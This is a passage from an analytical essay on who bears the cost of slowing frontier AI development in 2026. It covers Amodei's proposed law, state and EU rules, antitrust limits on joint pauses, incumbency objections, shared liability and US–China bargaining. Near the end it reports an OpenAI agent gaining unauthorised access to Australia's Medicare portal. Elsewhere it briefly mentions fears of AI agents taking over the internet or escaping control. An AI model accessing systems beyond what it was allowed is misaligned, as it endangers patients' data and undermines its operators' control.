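Anthropic could have cancelled its six-week delay at any time, and it could not make Google or Meta wait too. A law could have held Anthropic to the delay and imposed it on companies that had promised nothing. In the example of A and B, a law with heavy enough penalties for defection would let A rely on B's restraint without knowing whether B thought the rule was fair.

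Compulsory rules also bind developers that oppose them. A developer that argued against a law and lost may do only the minimum, especially if it suspects that a rival helped to write the law. Even a willing company may treat its legal duties differently from commitments it chose itself. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law, SB 53, while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as the real one. This could be harmless, since a company that might be fined for breaking a promise has reason to promise the state less than it intends to do. But an official who reads only the legal document would learn little about how the company makes decisions.

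Governments can also put pressure on companies without passing a law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. A rival could not have worked out from these cases what would happen to its own next model, which a published rule would at least have made clear.

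### Amodei's five principles

In June Amodei had asked for mandatory tests of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). His essay of 30 November went further. Diario TI gives the fullest account of its five principles for a law:

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, as well as before its release, and would report serious incidents.
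- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except through safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators would block models that passed set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but proposes no figures for the thresholds.

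The law would apply only to frontier companies. Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough because one company that refuses to comply could endanger the public, which is the problem B poses for A.

The burden of the 60- to 90-day wait would depend on what "much more capable" means. If regulators compared each model with the same company's previous one, leaders and followers would all wait, and a three-month lead would stay at about three months. If they compared it with the best model anywhere, only the leader would wait, and a 90-day wait could erase that lead. Anthropic would probably prefer the first definition and its followers the second. Both definitions are reasonable, so choosing between them would largely mean deciding which companies should be delayed.

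Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes shielding companies from lawsuits merely for following the rules. Some of his critics consider this much too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligent AI outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

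### Who pays under existing rules

Existing laws require much less than Amodei asks for. California and New York mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act also requires them to test their models. The White House accord, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, has no legal force.

| | Who it covers | Main duties | Largest fine | In force |
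|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models trained with over 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
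| EU AI Act | Models trained with over 10^25 operations, whatever the company's revenue | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure models, report incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor or evaluator, a board committee | None | Voluntary |

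Under all of these, each developer pays for its own precautions. The accord states as a principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). None requires a richer company to help a poorer one, so if restraint cost B much more than A, B would still have to bear the extra cost.

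For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, New York's maximum fine of $3 million is 0.006% of a year's sales, while the EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 3%. A $3 million fine might be enough to make the company publish a safety plan, because publishing one is cheap. It could not make the company delay a product by six weeks. The company's revenue over that time would be about $5.8 billion, and losing even a thousandth of it would cost more than the fine. New York does not require such a delay, but a legislature that did would need much larger penalties.

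The EU's rule covers smaller companies, because its computing threshold is ten times lower and it has no revenue threshold. A start-up with €10 million in annual revenue could in theory be fined more than that, although the European Commission, which imposes the fines, has to keep them proportionate. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model, which could cost the company more than the fine.

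The accord's duties depend heavily on how each company interprets them. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, so one company could commission a much harder audit than another and both could say they had complied. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding, but a company that ignored it would suffer only some damage to its reputation.

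The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would set compulsory rules for developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The original version would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A Utah bill with the same two thresholds as California's law passed a House committee without dissent, but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

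### Agreements to slow down

Competitors could agree to slow down without waiting for a law, but in the United States that might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

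A joint pause is a hard case because it looks like an agreement to limit output, a classic antitrust offence. The developers would say they were preventing a catastrophe, but courts have been wary of such arguments. An engineers' association once forbade its members to compete on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering could endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that the association could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI developers could reply that they would still compete on price and quality and were only postponing dangerous work. Nobody knows whether a court would accept this, and if they lost, people harmed by the agreement could usually claim three times their losses.

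Antitrust law is more lenient toward norms than toward contracts. Anthropic's delay was lawful because the company decided on it alone. If OpenAI had seen the announcement and chosen to wait too, that would normally also have been lawful, because a Sherman Act violation would require an agreement, and matching a rival's conduct does not prove one. But if the two chief executives had privately exchanged assurances first, a court might have found an agreement. Developers in an assurance game need such assurances, but because private ones are legally risky, they have to rely on public statements and outside evaluators.

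Antitrust law also complicates the side payment that makes restraint worthwhile for B. Drug companies have sometimes paid makers of cheaper copies to delay selling them. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that such payments can break antitrust law even when they settle a patent dispute. A payment from A to B for holding back a competing model would look much the same to a prosecutor, whatever A's reasons.

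Sharing safety research is much safer legally, because developers who exchange test methods still decide separately what to build and when to sell it. A US law on joint research, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, directs courts to judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would protect a joint laboratory for safety tests but not an agreement to stop training if the tests found a problem.

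It is harder to tell what companies may lawfully share when safety information also reveals their plans. In 2014 the US antitrust authorities said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this may not cover information about development pace, capabilities or release dates. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only models that were already public. Felstead suggests they may have feared more scrutiny if they included unreleased models, which are the ones a rival most needs to know about.

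Felstead proposes extending the joint research law to cover pauses tied to a specific danger, as long as they are temporary, transparent and open to review. He also suggests that companies could ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. A favourable reply would describe only what the department intended to do, and customers or state governments could still sue. His longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can stop companies from cooperating.

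### Whether companies need an exemption

In September Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support" (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. He also said companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time.

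Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks without one. Altman also reportedly told his staff that an industry standards body would have to operate without US government leadership, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

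Altman and Amodei may be talking about different kinds of cooperation. The companies' talks appeared to concern safety work rather than an agreement to slow down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. Altman is probably right that companies can share test methods or each decide to write safety cases. Amodei has a stronger case when it comes to limits on pace. OpenAI's chief scientist has since proposed limits based on perplexity, and an agreement to follow them would restrict what each company could build.

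Current and former antitrust officials from both parties doubt that AI companies need special treatment. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). His predecessor Lina Khan, now a critic of the industry, thinks existing laws can deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said the law does not prohibit genuine safety work. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered to meet any lab with a specific concern.

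These replies don't resolve the uncertainty about pauses. Kanter's assurance covers "legitimate collaboration", but whether an agreement to slow down would count is disputed. A proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, reportedly added to the annual defence bill, would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, but would not let them agree on how fast to develop AI.

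A law that set the pace directly would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a legal limit are not agreeing among themselves to set one. Rivals may also lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not cover joint appeals to the government. But critics of the large AI companies fear this kind of lobbying most.

### The incumbency objection

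Economists have long warned that incumbents, the companies already established in a market, may welcome regulation that costs them money if it costs their challengers more. When an industry shapes its regulation to its own advantage, economists call it regulatory capture.

The simplest version of the objection concerns fixed costs. Suppose a new law requires lawyers, auditors and tests that cost $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $200 million. The smaller company might have to leave the market, and the larger one would then face less competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes this argument against Amodei, saying that only rich, established companies could easily meet his requirements.

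David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, has emphasised the risk of delay. In August he attacked plans for an oversight body that would test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI" after the American offices where drivers queue for licences (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). He predicted that waiting for approval would badly slow the United States and that the system would end in regulatory capture. A month's wait resembles a fixed cost in that it is the same for every company but most harmful to one with nothing else to sell.

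In September Sacks applied the argument to voluntary coordination. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, saying that their companies had a duopoly at the frontier and did not need anyone's permission (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026)). He told them to stop pretending that they needed a cartel, a new approval process or evaluators to police weaker competitors. He also thought restraint would be good for their business, because they could face large claims over a damaging cyberattack and customers dislike unpredictable models.

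Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, puts more weight on conflicts of interest. He thinks many AI executives sincerely believe in the dangers they describe. But their companies are spending enormous sums on products that rivals can soon match. Mozilla estimated in September that leading American models were only about four months ahead of models anyone can download. This gives the companies a commercial reason to want rules that slow everyone else, so von Thun opposes letting them "form a safety cartel" (Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). The executives' sincerity does not remove this conflict, since people in bargaining experiments honestly came to believe in the rules that favoured them.

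The charge of protecting incumbents extends to the inspectors. The American Conservative says that METR, which evaluates Anthropic, is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. It also says that Anthropic is paying Accenture, another of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Such links do not show that its findings are biased, but a smaller rival could reasonably ask for a different inspector.

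A slowdown could benefit incumbents even if newcomers faced no new paperwork. A company that postpones its next model can keep selling its current one, and if its rivals postpone theirs too, it has less need to cut prices. Customers would then bear part of the safety cost by paying more or waiting longer for better products. That would be fair if the delay prevented a disaster, but an ordinary cartel would also have a motive to claim that it did.

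### How well the objection holds

Sacks's challenge depends on OpenAI and Anthropic being alone at the frontier. Google's autumn releases weakened that claim, and if OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped, Google might have reached the frontier within months. Sacks is right that the two companies can slow down a little without permission, and both have done so. His argument about self-interest applies to accidents over which injured customers or victims could sue, but a disaster whose damage exceeded a company's assets would cost it no more than a smaller one that bankrupted it.

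Amodei also proposes things that a company interested only in protection would probably not want. He would leave states free to pass stricter laws and let companies be sued even when they comply with the rules. In another discussion of his views, Lawfare reports that he repeatedly stresses sparing smaller companies that are not at the frontier. The strictest parts of his plan, the wait and the capability thresholds, would fall mainly on leaders like Anthropic. The resulting law could still be unfair, because lobbyists could keep the parts that burden challengers and drop the rest.

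The fixed-cost argument is weakest against laws with a size threshold. A company earning $200 million would be exempt from the main duties in California and New York. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, warns that differing state rules weigh most heavily on small businesses (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His concern is fair for the examples he gave, such as conflicting rules on checking users' ages, but a law for developers earning over $500 million does not apply to those businesses.

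Every threshold has gaps, however. One based on computing power covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a training run that cost $100 million now would cost about $3 million in ten years. A revenue threshold would miss a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing, although its model could be just as dangerous. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests using a company's total spending on AI research or computing instead. This would cover the rich laboratory without revenue and leave out most start-ups. It might still miss a small developer that found a much cheaper way to build a powerful model, and in the example of A and B, one such exemption is enough to cause the accident.

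Thresholds also do little to help the company most likely to challenge the leaders. A start-up stays exempt until it is nearly big enough to compete, and then takes on all the duties at once. Legislators could phase the duties in as a company grows, but not if its model is already dangerous.

Another reply is that taxpayers could pay for the tests, which would spare small companies a fee that large ones could easily afford. But inspection is only part of the cost of a rule, as the history of American meatpacking shows. In 1906, after Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle* exposed conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants, Senator Albert Beveridge wanted the packers to pay for federal inspection. The big packers wanted the Treasury to keep paying, and they won. Packers still had to have plants that would pass. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* summarises the work of the economist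 Patrick Newman, who argues that the big packers kept free inspectors while smaller competitors took on new duties.

Public funding also shifts a safety cost onto people who did not create the risk. A levy proportional to revenue would limit what small companies pay without charging taxpayers. At 0.1%, the company with $50 billion in revenue would pay $50 million and the one with $200 million would pay $200,000.

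Smaller companies would also benefit if they could help write the standards. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". The accord's signatories plan to develop standards at their own meetings, which is close to what he describes. But companies can still sway an open standards body by recruiting voters. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 new members to attend its annual meeting, and the proposal lost 394 to 390. The Supreme Court later held that one of the steel companies could be liable under antitrust law. An open AI standards body would need to limit how many votes a company could control and publish the reasons for its decisions.

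Independent oversight is the most important reply to the charge of protecting incumbents, because a neutral body could also decide where to set the thresholds and who should pay the levy. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers and is run by the industry under government supervision. Sacks dismisses the self-regulation as a "fig leaf" for a government agency. Ramzanali and Lenhart, by contrast, list the idea among the quick fixes that Congress should replace with a new expert agency. That agency would enforce rules on competition as well as safety, so it would have a reason to notice when a safety rule was keeping newcomers out.

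A public agency can be captured too, and it would have to hire experts from the industry or compete with industry salaries. The political prospects are also uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Neither majority is large enough to override a veto by President Trump, who rejected Amodei's call to slow down.

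### Sharing liability for catastrophes

Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* proposes a rule that would leave more decisions to the companies. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Each would pay according to how risky it was, which a formula might estimate from its computing power and AI revenue. American states have a similar arrangement for insurers, in which the surviving companies help pay the customers of one that fails.

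Suppose a developer causes $200 billion of damage and can pay only $50 billion. Under ordinary liability, the victims would bear the other $150 billion. Under Friedman's rule, three rivals with risk shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would pay $75 billion, $45 billion and $30 billion. If the developer's carelessness created a 1% chance of this disaster each year, the rival with the 50% share would have an expected loss of $750 million a year. That rival would then have good reason to share its safety tools with the careless developer or pay for outside inspections. This partly answers who would pay to police defectors.

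The careless developer's own incentives would change much less. It would still lose at most the $50 billion it had, so the rule depends on its rivals' ability to influence it. They would need to see its internal work, and an agreement among them to slow it down could raise the same antitrust questions as a joint pause. They might also insist that newcomers meet expensive standards before entering the market, and shared liability would give them a respectable reason to do so.

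The formula is also flawed because computing power and revenue measure a company's size better than its care, so a developer that doubled its spending on safety might owe just as much as before. Including the results of independent tests would improve the formula, but it would give companies another reason to dispute those results.

Even a perfect formula could not make the industry pay for everything. If the rival with the 20% share could pay only $10 billion of the $30 billion it owed, victims would lose $20 billion unless the other two covered it. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and thinks an AI-assisted pandemic could be worse. A loss of that size could exhaust the assets of every frontier developer, leaving victims and taxpayers to bear the rest.

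## Governments as competitors over AI

An American law could make Anthropic and Google pay for disasters the other caused, but it could not apply to a Chinese developer that trained and sold its models in China. Governments therefore have much the same problem as the companies they regulate. The United States and China might both be safer if both slowed AI development, but each worries about slowing down alone.

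### What a government gives up

The first cost is economic. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. That is about $800 billion in an economy of roughly $32 trillion. If a slowdown led companies to cut this investment by a tenth, they would spend $80 billion less, and the government would collect less tax. The domestic loss would be smaller, because many of the chips come from Taiwan. AI shares fell in the days after Amodei's September essay, as investors reacted to mere talk of a slowdown.

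The military harm is harder to estimate. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks by itself. The paper argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. Having the model first also helped defenders, as the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

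Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that "leading in AI" is too vague to be worth much. A drone needs factories, minerals and trained crews as well as software, and a better model helps only if the advantage lasts and the other side can't counter it. He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's position. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when discussing China he assumes that AI systems will obey whichever state builds them. A lead can still be valuable, since Mythos Preview was useful to defenders, but a government that takes the warnings seriously should place less value on being first to build something it may not control.

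### Where governments stand

President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI.) He also said that AI had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful". *AI slow down* (Kumari 2026) reports that he argued against slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". A government that believes there will be one final winner has less reason to cooperate, as does a company. Anthropic wants the United States to stay ahead, but says that calling the competition a race falsely implies a finish line.

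China's leaders speak more warmly about safety. In November Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China set out its terms in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which says all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold others back. Those terms would be hard to reconcile with any agreement that left American chip controls in place.

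Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, has accused Amodei of trying to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and shut China out of AI governance (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The charge has some basis, since Amodei presents pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead and wants tighter controls on China. But he would also accept limits on both countries, which would at first burden American developers more because they are further ahead.

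The European Union relies on binding law, which it applies to any company that offers a powerful model in its market. Before the United Nations met in September, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China endorsed the idea, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). Europe has few frontier developers, so most of the direct cost of such measures would fall on foreign companies. Europeans would face other disadvantages, such as getting new models later. In 2024 Meta withheld some models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

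Britain wants to broker an international agreement on AI. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree to under British leadership in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check them, and AI must stay out of the hands of bad actors.

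Few governments would object to any of these, partly because the list doesn't mention a slower pace or who would pay. The summit is also awkwardly timed. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), it will be held in November 2027, two months after the end of the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei feared that AI agents might become able to take over the internet.

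### Export controls as protection for a pause

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. Supporters say this lets the United States be cautious without losing its lead. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei imagined that the United States was two years ahead and could use six months of that lead to make its systems safe. In a September essay, he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If the lead is four months, using a quarter of it allows a delay of one month, which is shorter than the delay Anthropic announced in November.

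Anthropic claims that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to skip safety tests and make governments afraid to regulate. It also argues that China would offer better terms to a rival that was far ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* provides some theoretical support for the point about testing, since the leader in its model takes more precautions when everyone knows its lead is large.

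But a lead only makes it easier to slow down, and the Trump administration wants the lead without the slowdown. According to The Indian Express, Amodei thinks that widening the lead over the next three to five years would make it easier to negotiate limits later. Much of that lead would come too late for the dangers he expects within a year. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in measures that hold back its Chinese competitors, just as Nvidia has one in selling them chips.

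### Export controls as cost shifting

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the controls as sweeping, unilateral measures meant to slow China down. Whether they shift a safety cost depends on what the United States does with its lead. If it stops for six months to test its models, Chinese developers have borne part of the burden of the delay, because the ground they lost gave the United States room to stop. If it doesn't slow down, Chinese developers have lost the same ground without anyone gaining time for safety work.

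The controls also make caution harder in China. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter rules would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. A set of safety tests that used 1% of an American laboratory's computing power would use 11% at a laboratory with an eleventh as much. In the same paper, Anthropic complains that only 3 of China's 13 top laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. Scarce chips probably aren't the main reason, since publishing results takes no computing power, but making tests harder to run is unlikely to help.

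The effect of controls on China's incentive to accept a common rule depends on when they apply. Suppose China gets a payoff of 1 from joint restraint and 3 from defecting alone. If controls lower its payoff by 2 whatever it does, those payoffs fall to −1 and 1, and it still prefers to defect. If controls lower its payoff by 2 only when it defects, both payoffs are 1, and a small side payment would make restraint more attractive.

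American controls look more like the unconditional kind. The US government does not appear to have said what safety measures by China would lead it to lift them. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. Sales would then depend on the chips' age rather than on China's conduct.

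Supporters could reply that a chip shortage hurts a country most when it is trying to race, so even unconditional controls would reduce what China could gain by speeding up during an American pause. This is plausible for now, but the effect may fade. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Chan says that Chinese companies have responded by making their models more efficient, and that China is trying to produce nearly every part of the chip supply chain itself. If that succeeded, the United States would lose both its advantage and the concession it could have offered in negotiations.

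Anthropic thinks China is far from succeeding in building its own chip supply, citing an analysis that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also thinks China is probably many years behind. But he said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip it can buy under licence, while it builds its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If China doesn't want many of these chips, permission to buy them gives it little reason to make a deal.

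Evasion of export controls would also make it harder to verify that China was keeping to a speed limit. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. Some Chinese companies reportedly train models in South-East Asian data centres. Inspectors checking China's compliance would have to find these machines, and the controls give their owners a reason to hide them.

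A very large lead could also be dangerous, because a country that expects to fall behind permanently has less to lose by acting now. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI.

### The US–China dialogue

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would be "by November 2026", while China's State Council said "in November 2026". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

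On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). An incident channel could do that with fairly little effort. A government that had lost control of an AI agent could use it to warn the other side, which might otherwise mistake the accident for an attack. But the September statements do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. They also do not cover export controls or the pace of development.

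Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", though this is hard to confirm (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and Udinmwen adds that neither side has explained how it would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In 2024, while Biden was president, both governments published a narrower agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

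So some kind of exchange took place in November, as promised, but it isn't clear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue or whether the incident channel is working. The military agreement could require some sacrifice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. But Bessent spoke of "major" military operations, and without a written definition either side could call a particular operation minor.

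### How costs reach other countries

The American rule of 16 November, which took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, shows how a contest between two countries can burden others. It requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from using the chips in overseas data centres. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, so a Malaysian data centre company faces a delay that an American competitor in Malaysia avoids.

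Governments can also cut off access to finished models. The US Commerce Department's June order on Anthropic's newest models excluded all foreign nationals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order was short-lived, but a foreign bank that relied on one of those models for its defences would have had to replace the model at once because of a decision its own government had no part in.

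AI accidents can also affect countries other than the one where the system was built. An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia does not build frontier models and had no say in how OpenAI trained or contained its agents. Access alone does not establish that any patient was harmed, which would depend on whether the agent read, copied or changed personal records.

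Existing rules also do little for victims in other countries, such as Australia. Incident reports under California and New York law go to those states, and the new US–China channel connects only those two governments. If an intruder exposes patients' records and serious harm is likely, Australian privacy law requires the organisation that held the records to tell the patients. The victim therefore has to warn people even if a developer's mistake caused the intrusion.

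Compensation would be harder to get. Australia's main offence of unauthorised access to data requires intent, which is difficult to prove if nobody told an agent to break in. A patient could try to sue OpenAI, but would need records that OpenAI controls to show what the agent did. The patient would also have far fewer resources for a lawsuit than Hugging Face, which decided not to sue.

Governments can't always tell who is responsible for an AI-enabled attack. In late November a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. Burnham said AI tools had enabled it, but investigators had not established who was behind it. Britain had meanwhile put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. British taxpayers will pay for those precautions even if the models that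 threaten the country were developed abroad.

### What a bargain could offer

A bargain that requires more restraint also requires more compensation. The Indian Express reports that Amodei would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons. Neither government would give up much under such a ban, so neither would need much compensation, if any. He would later consider a mutual speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Both countries would give up far more under that limit, and Kumari notes that Amodei thinks the temptation to break a broad limit could be enormous.

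Advanced chips would be the most obvious thing to offer China, but they could defeat the purpose. If the United States delivered in advance chips worth 3 to B, B's payoff from joint restraint would rise from 1 to 4, but its payoff from defecting alone would rise from 3 to 6. B would still defect, and would have more computing power to race with. Renting computing power to China would be safer for the United States, which could cut off access after a breach, but the November rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting it.

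After the June order, China, as the recipient, could reasonably fear that Washington would withdraw access over an unrelated dispute. A joint committee with equal votes, like the one that runs the ozone fund, could decide when a breach justified stopping the supply. Neither government has proposed such a committee for AI.

Safety tools are less risky to share, although some of them also make AI more capable. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which would help governments that can't afford to test models themselves. The institute's American equivalent has about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to WSOC-TV. But The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the British institute warns of "significant limitations" in current safety methods. Better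 tests would make restraint easier, but they can't guarantee that a model is safe.

Help with cyber defence might appeal most to countries outside the AI race. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview so that they could fix their software. Fixes they release for widely used programs protect users everywhere, including in countries that reject every safety agreement, but a developer or government can limit early access to those that cooperate. No government appears to have offered early access in return for restraint.

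| Possible benefit | Who has offered it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tools | Britain; the United States and China to each other | Advice and an exchange of testing methods |
| Chips | The United States | Older chips under licence, with no link to restraint |
| Help with cyber defence | Anthropic | Early access for partners it chose |
| A say in the rules | Britain, China and the United Nations | Talks or proposed bodies without binding powers |

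Some countries outside the race could bargain hard for these benefits. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply chips or the machines that make them, so the United States needs their help to enforce its export controls, and their companies lose sales to China when they give it. A poor country that imports all its AI has little to offer except its acceptance of the rules, which matters for legitimacy but gives the country hardly any power to demand the benefits.

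A say in the rules may be the easiest thing to offer such countries. Britain's G20 plan would include Australia and give the African Union a seat, but most governments would not have their own seat. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and the United Nations set up a dialogue on AI governance that all its members can join but that has no binding powers. Adding those powers would make membership more valuable to a country like Kenya, but it would also create the kind of "globalist regulation" that Trump has promised to oppose.
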